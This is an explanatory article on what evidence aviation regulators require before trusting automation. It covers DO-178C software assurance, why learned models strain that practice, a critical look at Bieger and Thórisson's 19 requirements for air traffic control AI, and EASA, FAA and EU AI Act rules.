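# Requirements for trustworthy automation in safety-critical domains, and whether general AI architectures can meet them

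## What must automation prove before lives can depend on it?

A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Air traffic control, flight control, driving, medicine and nuclear power all contain such functions, and machines already perform many of them. Engineers and regulators in these fields want evidence in advance that a machine meets its safety requirements, not just a good record. The planned work that produces this evidence is called assurance.

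Machine learning has unsettled the practice of proving automation safe, because much of the usual evidence assumes that an engineer wrote the system's instructions, while a learned system takes its behaviour from data. Researchers and regulators now ask that learned systems be understandable to people, withstand changed conditions and recognise their own limits. Some researchers add that these systems must keep learning in service. Researchers disagree about whether any existing kind of AI, from small neural networks to architectures designed for general intelligence, can meet all these demands. Understanding the demands requires knowing the older practice, which civil aviation has worked out in great detail.

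### From the severity of a failure to a tolerated rate

Before anyone writes software, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways each function of an aircraft could fail and how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. They then place each failure in one of five severity classes. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a tolerated failure rate for each class. The class also determines the software's assurance level, which is how rigorously it must be developed. arc42's *DO-178C*, an outline of the main standard for airborne software, gives the levels shown in the last column.

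| Severity class | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | Software level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
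| Minor | Slightly smaller margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde from rough estimates. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. They therefore set a limit of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. Adding up the risk from every hazard to check it against that limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. Each condition could then occur at most once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

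The figure of one hundred did not come from a count. The FAA has kept it because safety in service has remained acceptable, but warns that a calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is calculated to be, so designers add backups. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided that the failures are independent.

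This arithmetic is hard to apply to software. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a program either contains a mistake or does not. If both channels run the same program, the same input will trigger the same mistake in both. Testing can't run long enough to show that the program is safe, either. John Rushby estimates in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that an aircraft type operates for about a billion hours over its life, while only about a hundred thousand hours of testing are feasible. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts disciplined development as evidence that engineers have found and corrected their errors, and it requires more rigor when a malfunction could do more harm.

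### How engineers assure ordinary software

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the procedure for DO-178B, the predecessor of today's DO-178C. Developers first write requirements, a finite list of things the software must do, each specific enough to test. They refine these into more detailed requirements and write code to satisfy them. They also record links between requirements, code and tests, so an inspector can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a piece of code and find out why it is there.

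Testers then write test cases from the requirements rather than from the code. A tester who takes expected results from the code will tend to confirm whatever the code does and will miss any requirement the programmer forgot.

A program can pass all these tests and still contain code that serves no requirement, so engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code ran during the tests. Code that never ran may mean that the tests were incomplete, that a requirement is missing, or that the software has a function nobody intended.

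The assurance level determines how thoroughly tests must cover the code. Level D requires tests of the high-level requirements but no structural coverage. Level C also requires every statement to run at least once. Level B adds that every decision in the code must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

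An example from Hayhurst and colleagues shows the difference. A program should divide z by x if x is greater than 1 *and* y equals 0. One test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the statement, but it would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". MC/DC also requires a case in which x is greater than 1 but y is not 0, and in that case the mistake produces a wrong result. Testing every combination would be more thorough, but a decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1 tests. Real airborne code contains decisions with more than 36 conditions. With 36 separate inputs, testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, while MC/DC could need only 37.

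If the tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage analysis shows that the tests reached all the code, engineers have better grounds for believing that nothing unintended remains, though they still don't have proof. NASA's software handbook lists standards with coverage requirements similar to aviation's for the most critical code in cars, nuclear plants and spacecraft.

### Where a learned model breaks the chain

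A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple function. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many passes through example data until the outputs match the examples closely enough. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics manufacturers, describes how this affects each link of the conventional chain.

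The first difficulty is writing detailed requirements. A team can require that a camera system find the runway, but it cannot specify, pixel by pixel, what makes a grey patch a runway. Teams often use machine learning for this reason, and the example data take the place of the detailed requirements.

Engineers also cannot trace a neural network's individual weights to the requirements they serve. Nor can they easily trace the finished weights back to the data and design choices that produced them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) attributes this second difficulty to the randomness, opacity and scale of modern systems.

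Structural coverage also fails, because it becomes too easy to achieve. In an ordinary program, each input takes one route through the branches, so testers need many inputs to reach all the code. In a typical neural network, every input passes through every layer, and every neuron computes something. A single test case can therefore give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, and the tester learns nothing from it about unintended behaviour.

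Testers of a neural network lack a reason to think that a pass on one input carries over to the next. With ordinary code, an engineer can read the logic and see that similar inputs run through the same few lines. Testers can still repeat a test on a trained network whose weights no longer change. Such a network only does arithmetic, so it will normally give the same output for the same input on the same hardware and software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, which states that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then treats the network's output as non-deterministic too, but a statistical link between requirements and implementation does not imply that.

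Rushby argues that assurance needs requirements, a visible design and records of development, and that machine learning offers only training data. This is too strong for some systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. A large table already lists the correct advice for each combination of conditions, and the network only compresses the table to fit in an aircraft computer's small memory. The table is a complete specification, so a computer can check the network against it entry by entry, which is not possible for a runway detector because it has no such table.

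### The conditions a system is for

The same network gives a compact example of an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. It is part of HCAS, a simplified, open-source collision-avoidance system for encounters between two aircraft. HCAS either reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The domain consists of ranges for the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading and for the time to closest approach, together with the previous advice and the two aircraft's speeds. The designers fixed both speeds at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots.

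Two light aircraft flying at that speed fall inside the domain, as long as the other values are in range. An airliner at cruising speed, roughly four times as fast, falls outside it. The network would still produce advice for the airliner, with no sign that the advice no longer had a basis. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA calls a model's output intended behaviour for inputs inside the domain and unintended behaviour for inputs outside it. Assurance covers only inputs inside the domain, so a pilot, a separate monitor or the system itself has to notice when the aircraft leaves it. This is fairly simple when the boundary is a speed, but much harder when it is the amount of glare a camera can tolerate.

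### Three kinds of system

HCAS uses a task-specific neural network, trained for one function with fixed inputs and outputs. Collins Aerospace took the same approach with its Recommended Cruise Level function. A compact network suggests an altitude, and the pilot decides whether to accept it. Because the function only advises, it counts as level D.

Pretrained models, such as large language models, are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. Their breadth makes it hard to list every requirement in advance or to define where the operational design domain ends. EASA deferred large language models to later editions of its 2024 machine-learning guidance.

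General AI architectures are designs meant to learn and perform many kinds of task, usually with explicit machinery for reasoning or planning. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, was designed to work with too little knowledge and too few computing resources. AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, controls its actions with small causal models that it builds from experience. Both keep learning while they operate, which is hard to reconcile with the practice of testing a finished product and then leaving it unchanged.

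### Trustworthy, trusted, and three questions

A system is trustworthy to the extent that it deserves reliance, and trusted to the extent that people rely on it. People may trust a system more or less than it deserves. Rushby lists several fatal car crashes under the description "Level 2 used as Level 4". Level 2 automation steers and brakes but needs the driver to watch the road constantly, whereas Level 4 automation drives without supervision in the conditions it was designed for. One Tesla failed to detect a truck crossing its path, and another hit the median in March 2018. In Rushby's view, people relied on these systems beyond their capabilities.

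Distrust can be misplaced too. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that the newer ACAS X is meant to replace, often raises false alerts, which add to pilots' workload. Pilots who have had many false alerts may hesitate when one is real. A better interface or a persuasive explanation can also raise people's trust without changing the underlying system, so users' confidence is weak evidence of safety.

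Any property that people demand of automation raises three questions that need separate answers: whether the system has it, whether anyone can show that it does, and whether safe operation requires it.

The collision-avoidance network shows how much the answers can differ. The better networks that Christensen and colleagues trained matched at least 97% of the data but not all of it, so they do not agree with the specification on every entry. The team can show exactly where each network is wrong because it checked the entire table. Safe operation does not require a perfect network, since a small additional table can hold the correct advice for those entries. This guarantee covers only the points listed in the table, and conditions between them need a further argument. A runway detector, by contrast, might be right about every image it will ever receive, but a regulator would still have good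 reason to refuse it if nobody could show that beforehand.

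## Which properties does air traffic control demand of a learning system?

The collision-avoidance network does one job with the same few inputs every time, whereas air traffic controllers must space out arriving aircraft, look for flights on converging paths, hand traffic over to neighbouring sectors and answer pilots' requests, all at once and under rules that can change from one day to the next. *Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) lists 19 requirements for a machine that could gradually take over such work, and scores eight approaches to AI against them. In Bieger and Thórisson's judgement, deep neural networks fail almost all of the requirements, while the general architectures NARS and AERA meet nearly all of them.

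Their workshop paper is also about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn anything a person can. Definitions of AGI tend to be vague, so they started from a job that people already do. They reason that if automating a controller's job requires some property, then a machine able to learn every human job must have it too. That step is sound, but it is less clear that automating the job requires all 19 properties.

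### Requirements from a real job

Arrival control means bringing aircraft to the runway with enough time between them. The controller predicts when each aircraft will land, looks for pairs that would land too close together, and asks pilots to speed up or slow down. *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control* (2018), a technical report by the same two researchers, splits the job into decisions and describes the information each one uses and how to judge the result. The Icelandic aviation body Isavia paid for part of the work.

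The report also describes a toy version for early experiments. It has a fixed number of aircraft, and the only possible instruction changes one aircraft's speed by 10%. The system earns 10 points for each landing and loses 1,000 if another aircraft lands within a minute. Suppose one aircraft is 30 nautical miles from the runway and another is 31.5, both flying at 180 knots. They will land after 10 and 10.5 minutes, which is too close. If the first speeds up by 10%, to 198 knots, it will land after about 9.1 minutes, about 1.4 minutes before the second. The system must also check that the faster aircraft will not land too soon after the one ahead of it.

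In practice, wind changes arrival times, pilots can turn down a request, and new aircraft keep entering the area. Controllers have spent decades refining a way of working that produces very few critical errors, so Bieger and Thórisson consider it unacceptable for one large system to take over everything at once. They argue that even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people on average may not be used, because nobody can be sure that it won't fail unpredictably. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) has raised the same concern about machine learning.

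Bieger and Thórisson want a machine that starts with a few small tasks alongside a human controller and takes on more as it learns. Most of the 19 requirements follow from that plan.

### Learning on the job

A system for air traffic control must be able to learn from four kinds of material available at an air traffic centre. It must learn to copy controllers' decisions from records that pair each decision with the information the controller had. It must learn to predict where aircraft will go next from recorded traffic, even if nobody has marked the good and bad decisions in it. In a simulator, it must learn by trying out instructions and receiving rewards or penalties for the results. It must also learn from controllers when they demonstrate a technique or explain a rule.

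An air traffic control system needs to learn from more than one source. Copying controllers' decisions assumes that the controllers decided well. Rewards are hard to interpret, since an arrival takes at least half an hour and the system can't tell from a safe landing which instruction helped, if any did. To learn from a demonstration, the system may have to work out what the controller was trying to achieve.

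Five more requirements make up cumulative learning, in which new knowledge builds on old. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative Learning*, define it roughly as continually working new information into one unified body of knowledge. For a controller's assistant, it involves:

- **Multitask learning.** The system must learn more than one task, because a controller provides many services.
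- **Online learning.** It must learn from each experience as it comes, without going over the same data many times.
- **Lifelong learning.** It must keep learning throughout its working life, without a designer stepping in to run each round.
- **Transfer learning.** It must use what it knows in new tasks. A system that can predict landing times can use the predictions to find conflicts. Learning the second task must not erase the first, but the system must still be able to correct old knowledge that turns out to be wrong.
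- **Few-shot learning.** It must learn from one or a few examples, so that a controller who has corrected a mistake does not have to correct it again.

Online and lifelong learning are easy to confuse, but a system can do either without the other. An online learner could learn in real time during a month of trials and then stop for good. A lifelong learner might collect data every day and retrain itself only at night, for years.

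### Flexibility and understanding

Seven requirements concern flexibility. The system must be modular, so that a controller can switch off any learned subtask and keep the rest. For example, a controller might want landing-time predictions but prefer to choose the speed changes personally. This modularity is limited because subtasks depend on one another. If the controller switches off the predictions, conflict detection cannot work unless a person supplies the landing times.

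The system must also account for its limits. It should estimate how risky a situation is given its abilities, and notify a person when its confidence is low. The technical report suggests training a system on calm weather first and adding wind and rain later. Until the system has learned about wind, it could manage calm-weather cases itself and pass windy ones to a controller.

A robust system should still make good decisions when it meets unfamiliar conditions without warning, or at worst its performance should decline gradually. Adaptability concerns changes that people know about and can tell the system. If the minimum separation between aircraft changes, a controller should be able to give the system the new figure and have it adapt almost at once. Bieger and Thórisson count retraining one module as intermediate adaptability and retraining the whole system as a lack of it.

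Natural growth means that users can add tasks by training and teaching the system, without shutting it down for reprogramming. The system must also handle time, which includes coping with the varying delay between an instruction and its effect, and interrupting routine work when something urgent comes up.

The last of the seven properties is the ability to handle input and output of varying size. The number of aircraft in range changes constantly, but many learning methods accept only a list of numbers of fixed length. Engineers can reserve space for, say, 50 aircraft and leave the unused places blank, but then the system cannot take in a 51st.

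The other three requirements concern understanding. A legible system stores what it has learned in a form people can read, such as rules or program code. A traceable system lets people follow a decision at a useful level of detail, even if some steps are opaque. A controller might see that the system predicted two landings 30 seconds apart and therefore slowed the second aircraft, without knowing how it calculated the times. A verifiable system consists of functions small enough to check automatically, which would help with certification. Bieger and Thórisson do not explain how engineers could verify a function that keeps changing after the check.

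### Scoring designs without running them

Bieger and Thórisson scored the approaches by checking their designs for the parts each requirement calls for, without running any systems. They present this as a complement to testing, useful when a system does not exist yet or nobody has data on its performance.

Besides deep networks, NARS and AERA, they scored five approaches:

- Reinforcement learning (RL) improves by trial and error, guided by rewards.
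- Hierarchical RL does the same with a task divided into subtasks.
- The X classifier system (XCS) evolves a population of if-then rules.
- Inductive programming infers short programs from examples.
- A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions.

In the table, ✓ means a representative design meets the requirement with minimal or no changes. A ± means someone might, with some effort, create a variation that meets it, and a dash means the approach does not meet it. NARS and AERA share a column because their scores are identical.

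| Requirement | Deep networks | RL | Hierarchical RL | XCS | Inductive programming | Decision trees | NARS and AERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns from examples | ✓ | ± | ± | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Learns without feedback | ± | – | – | ± | ± | ± | ✓ |
| Learns from rewards | ± | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ± | ✓ |
| Learns from teaching | ± | ± | ± | ± | ± | ± | ✓ |
| Multitask learning | ± | ± | ± | ± | ± | ± | ✓ |
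| Lifelong learning | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Transfer learning | – | – | ✓ | ± | ✓ | ± | ✓ |
| Online learning | – | ✓ | ✓ | ± | ± | ± | ✓ |
| Few-shot learning | – | – | – | ± | ± | ± | ✓ |
| Robust to change | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Aware of its limits | – | – | – | ± | – | – | ✓ |
| Modular | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ± | ✓ |
| Adapts to new specifications | – | – | ± | ± | ± | ± | ✓ |
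| Natural growth | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Handles time | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Variable input and output | – | – | – | – | ± | – | ✓ |
| Legible | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Traceable | – | – | ± | ± | ✓ | ✓ | ± |
| Verifiable in small parts | – | – | ± | ✓ | ± | – | ✓ |
| **Total ✓ / ± / –** | 1 / 4 / 14 | 2 / 3 / 14 | 4 / 6 / 9 | 5 / 9 / 5 | 6 / 8 / 5 | 3 / 9 / 7 | 18 / 1 / 0 |

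Deep networks fully meet only one requirement, learning from examples. Bieger and Thórisson acknowledge that these networks often perform very well, but object that people cannot interpret the activity inside a network, introduce subtasks one at a time or adapt just one part of it. Training also takes many passes over large amounts of data, and a network that learns a second task tends to forget the first. This assessment dates from 2018, before large language models came into wide use.

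The methods built from rules, programs or questions are much easier to understand, but each has a practical weakness. Inductive programming usually needs a programmer to write most of the program and leaves only minor details to learning. XCS has trouble when rewards come long after the action, as they do with aircraft arrivals. Decision trees can learn online, but the resulting trees may be poor.

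Only NARS and AERA score at all on lifelong learning, robustness, natural growth and the handling of time. The only ± either receives is for traceability, because the record of their reasoning can grow too long for a person to follow. Bieger and Thórisson believe NARS meets every requirement or that developers could adapt it to do so. They say demonstrations of AERA cover a rather extensive range of the requirements.

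### How far to trust the scores

These scores are the judgements of Bieger and Thórisson, who describe no check on whether other experts would give the same marks. At least one score changed within weeks. RL gets only ± for learning from rewards in the technical report from May 2018, although the method is designed to do exactly that, and ✓ in the July paper. The May table also has a column for coping with complex chains of cause and effect, where NARS and AERA get ticks and the other six approaches get question marks.

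Thórisson also had a stake in the result, because he and Eric Nivel originally conceived and designed AERA, according to its website. AERA's aims include coping with novelty, learning throughout life and degrading gracefully, all of which are among the 19 requirements. This overlap made a high score for AERA very likely, but it doesn't mean that anyone rigged the test. Someone who believes that automation needs these properties will naturally build a system around them.

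Both researchers later worked with Pei Wang, who created NARS. In their joint paper, Thórisson and colleagues name NARS and AERA as systems that explicitly address the full scope of cumulative learning.

The ticks for NARS and AERA look generous, even though the table allows a ✓ for a system that needs minimal changes. Bieger and Thórisson estimate that a graduate student would need about a year, with extensive expert help, to learn NARS well enough to build a working version for the project. For AERA, the technical report estimates 24 person-months or more, partly because the original developers had left the university. Some of that time would be spent understanding a difficult system rather than changing it, but neither system was ready for use in air traffic control.

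A more serious problem is that a design can contain a mechanism that works badly. NARS can represent its own knowledge and limitations, so it gets a ✓ for awareness of its limits. But a controller would need to know whether NARS is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, including in weather it has rarely encountered, and nobody can find that out by reading the design. The paper's text is more cautious than its table here: NARS "should be" robust to change, and people can interpret its models "in principle".

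Inspection can also underrate a system. Whether engineers can verify a system depends on its task as well as its design, but the 2018 table scores only designs. The table gives deep networks a dash for verifiability, yet the collision-avoidance network was easy to check because its task came with a complete specification.

None of the 19 requirements sets a standard for how reliably the system must keep aircraft apart. Bieger and Thórisson note that human controllers earn trust through measures such as certification, regular evaluation and retraining, and that AI systems had been through almost none of these. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) have since tested AI on an adapted version of the basic course that the British air traffic company NATS gives its trainees. Two experimental programs each controlled simulated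 traffic in three half-hour exercises that the programs' developers had not seen, while instructors graded them.

One program, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, so it would probably do well on legibility. In January 2025 it was unsatisfactory in all four areas assessed. After revisions, it passed planning, controlling and coordination in August but still failed safety. The other program, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths. It also failed safety in its only assessment.

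The assessors' comments include no case in which either program breached the separation minimum of 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. The programs failed because the course demands more than that. Trainees must give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if they say nothing further, and the instructors noted six occasions when Hawk had not done so. An inspector who only checked that Hawk had separation rules could easily have missed these lapses.

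Carvell and colleagues also checked whether the graders agreed with each other. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees and programs. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), well above chance. Three exercises are still far too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure, and they did not include radio communication. But unlike the 2018 scores, the tests provide evidence of how a system behaves.

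### Does the job need all nineteen?

Controllers already use automation that would fail many of the listed requirements. A short-term conflict alert warns them when two aircraft look likely to come too close. *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters*, from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, describes a version that also uses data sent by the aircraft, such as the altitude the pilot has selected, to reduce nuisance alerts. SESAR JU calls the alert a "valuable safety net" and says that such systems can give up to two minutes' warning.

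Engineers have to tune the alert, especially near airports, where aircraft fly closer together and turn more often. The alert is useful even though it does not learn and therefore fails all nine requirements about learning.

A job may require automation to keep up with change without requiring it to learn, even if human controllers do the job by learning. When the minimum separation changes, a human controller has to learn the new figure, but an ordinary program can read it from a settings file that an engineer can edit and test. Some of the requirements also concern how developers build a skill, but if a system resolves conflicts reliably, whether it could have learned to do so from rewards makes no difference to the passengers.

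Bieger and Thórisson can reply that they meant their 19 requirements for automation that starts small and expands to cover the whole job, not for a single tool. They offer the list as a minimum that may not be sufficient, and they write in their technical report that the approach is probably overkill for a simple task that programmers can code by hand and that nobody expects to change or extend. Unlike a conflict alert, which never has to take on a second task, a system that starts with arrivals and later takes on handovers and pilots' requests must add skills without losing old ones, and the controllers beside it must know when it can't handle a situation.

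That reply is convincing for the kind of system they have in mind, but according to Carvell and colleagues, no operational system anywhere automates controllers' decisions. The FAA's new AI tool, SMART, doesn't automate them either. It combines about 200 streams of data on weather, traffic and staffing to suggest better routes and schedules. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (2026) reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, and that staff are supposed to review every suggestion. The chief executive of the company that built it told KUNR that controllers will still keep aircraft separated (*Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026). The FAA started using it around Washington in September 2026 and had taken it nationwide by November (Broderick, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, 2026).

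Automation could also take over more of the job without any single system learning in service. Engineers could train each new function separately, test it and install it as an update. This is closer to how aviation regulators have started. Bieger and Thórisson judged using a separate algorithm for each subtask inferior because it would make the whole system harder to understand and less able to identify its limits and build on earlier learning. They may be right, but they did not build both kinds of system and compare them.

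## What do regulators require today?

Unlike Bieger and Thórisson, the aviation regulators EASA and the FAA don't require a system to learn from a teacher or pick up new tasks. But they ask for far more evidence, enough to prove that the system does a specified job in specified conditions. Both have begun with frozen models, whose parameters don't change in service.

How firmly a regulator can insist on a requirement depends on the kind of document that contains it. Binding law applies to everyone who wants a product approved, and in aviation much of it is general. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* points out that the agency's rules already require any aircraft system, which would include a neural network, to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard.

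A voluntary standard, such as DO-178C, describes one detailed way to satisfy the law. Developers may propose another method, but most follow DO-178C because both agencies accept it. Draft guidance describes what a regulator expects to require, but the regulator can still change it. Most of the detailed requirements for machine learning in aircraft are still in draft.

### EASA's framework

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper, and published Issue 02 of it in March 2024. Although it runs to 283 pages, EASA warns that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. It can affect real projects all the same, because EASA can write the paper's objectives into the conditions for approving a particular product. The framework has four building blocks:

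- **Trustworthiness analysis.** The developer describes what the system does and for whom, then assesses its safety, information security and ethical risks.
- **AI assurance.** The developer gathers evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, and arranges for the system to record enough data for engineers and accident investigators.
- **Human factors.** The developer works out how users will understand the output, share work with the system and recover from errors and failures.
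- **Safety risk mitigation.** The developer adds protection where nobody can fully explain how the model works.

EASA also sorts applications into AI levels by how much authority people give them. At Level 0, the system analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts by itself while a person oversees it, and at Level 3 it runs with little or no human intervention in real time.

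An assistant for arrival control would be Level 1 if it suggested slowing an aircraft and waited for the controller to decide. It would be Level 2 if it sent the instruction itself while the controller watched and could cancel it, and Level 3 if it sent the instruction with no controller watching.

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. Suppose a display helps a pilot judge the aircraft's height in fog. The display is only Level 1 because the pilot makes every decision, but it needs a high assurance level because a wrong reading could kill everyone on board.

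Human oversight does not remove that risk. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs training, alerts, a way to override the system and a role they can realistically perform when things go wrong.

### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance to replace the parts of conventional assurance that do not work for machine learning. Learning assurance is the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and handle inputs it has not seen before.

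Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests go up the right side, each checking the requirements opposite. For a learned component, EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the work involved, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The team writes requirements for the component and defines its operational design domain.
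2. It collects data and checks that they are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of that domain. It then divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. It trains the model and keeps records that let an auditor trace each version back to its data and settings.
4. It measures the model's performance on data kept apart from training, and tests how the model responds to noise and unusual conditions.
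5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. It puts the component into the wider system and tests the whole against the original requirements.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes the operational design domain central to learning assurance but gives no further guidance on this and similar concepts.

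The fifth step matters because developers train models on powerful machines, often with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft. Small differences in arithmetic between those machines and the aircraft's computer can change the model's output. If the manufacturer later replaces the aircraft's computer, the old approval does not carry over automatically, so the manufacturer must work out which evidence still holds.

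In the fourth step, EASA also wants a number for how well the test results will generalise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple version. Suppose a frozen model gets a fraction *e* of *n* independent test cases wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate is then no higher than

*e* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

If a runway detector gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, *e* is 1%. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 1.2%, so the true error rate is at most about 2.2%.

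This bound holds only if the test images come from the same conditions as the images in service, so it is of little use for a foggy airport if the test set has no images of one. Engineers also still have to justify how they get from an error rate per image to a failure rate per flight hour, because one wrong image among hundreds may do no harm, while glare could spoil every image during a landing. The European research project MLEAP studied practical methods for generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

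### What Issue 02 leaves out

EASA said it would initially accept no learned component at assurance levels A or B, the two strictest. It also limited the first applications to offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before it enters service. A developer cannot get a lower assurance level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

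According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA set its limit because there is little operational experience and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. The limit therefore reflects what developers can show, and does not imply that every neural network is less reliable than ordinary code.

A blanket limit also restricts systems that are unusually easy to check. It would exclude the collision-avoidance network from levels A and B, even though that network has a complete specification. The argument for a blanket limit is that such systems are rare, and a regulator with little experience may misjudge which ones are safe to exempt.

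### What the June 2026 draft changes

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly represented knowledge), and Level 3, including operations with no human user present.

Adding symbolic AI matters for general architectures such as NARS, which reasons with explicit statements. But EASA's announcement mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor large language models. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) gives more detail, quoting the draft as placing artificial general intelligence "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified" and limiting the guidance to systems built for specific jobs. According to the post, the draft does cover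 large language models, but would allow ready-made models only under strict limits on how critical their use is.

These details are second-hand, and EASA may revise the draft in response to comments. If the blog is right, EASA excludes general systems because of their purpose, not the techniques they use. A developer might then seek approval for a general reasoning program confined to one specified function, but a system meant to expand from handling landing times to doing a controller's whole job would have no route to approval.

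The blog also describes a new allowance called net safety benefit. Regulators have traditionally certified systems based on the consequences of failure, without giving credit for accidents the systems prevent. Under the draft, a system shown to make flying safer overall could drop one assurance level, unless its failure could be catastrophic. But developers would need good evidence of the benefit, which may be as hard to produce as the evidence they would no longer need.

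Language models may reach aviation sooner as tools on the ground. At an EASA event, the Lufthansa Group described its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. Under EASA's approach, such a tool may need no formal qualification if a mechanic independently verifies everything it suggests. If people rely on an unchecked answer in safety-related work, the tool must first be qualified with a rigour that matches the risk.

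### From guidance to law

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. This formal draft of new rules sets out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems at Levels 1 and 2. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments, so the proposal remained a draft.

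A second EASA proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the proposal's date, but it had not yet appeared when AVweb reported. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the agency's work running until 2027.

Pilots and manufacturers want different things from the new rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the sole decision-makers. That position conflicts with both Level 2 and Level 3, because even a Level 2 system can take some decisions automatically. It is also hard to reconcile with existing automation, since an autopilot makes many small corrections without the pilot's approval.

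The *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* from AIA, the US manufacturers' body, argues that AI should face no higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. This is reasonable for the tolerated rate of failures, because a fatal failure is equally bad whichever kind of system causes it. But showing that AI is equally safe may require different evidence, because much of the evidence used for conventional code is not available for a neural network.

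AIA also wants aviation regulators to leave bias and discrimination to others, whereas EASA assesses ethics as part of its framework. The FAA is closer to AIA but makes an exception for bias that affects safety. For example, a pilot health monitor that works less well for some ethnic groups would be a safety problem, so its designer would have to show that it works for all pilots.

NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU AI Act, which is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act contains general duties for high-risk AI, including three that overlap with the demands described so far:

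- **Article 13** requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Their instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks.
- **Article 14** requires that people can oversee a system, understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- **Article 15** requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning in service, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning.

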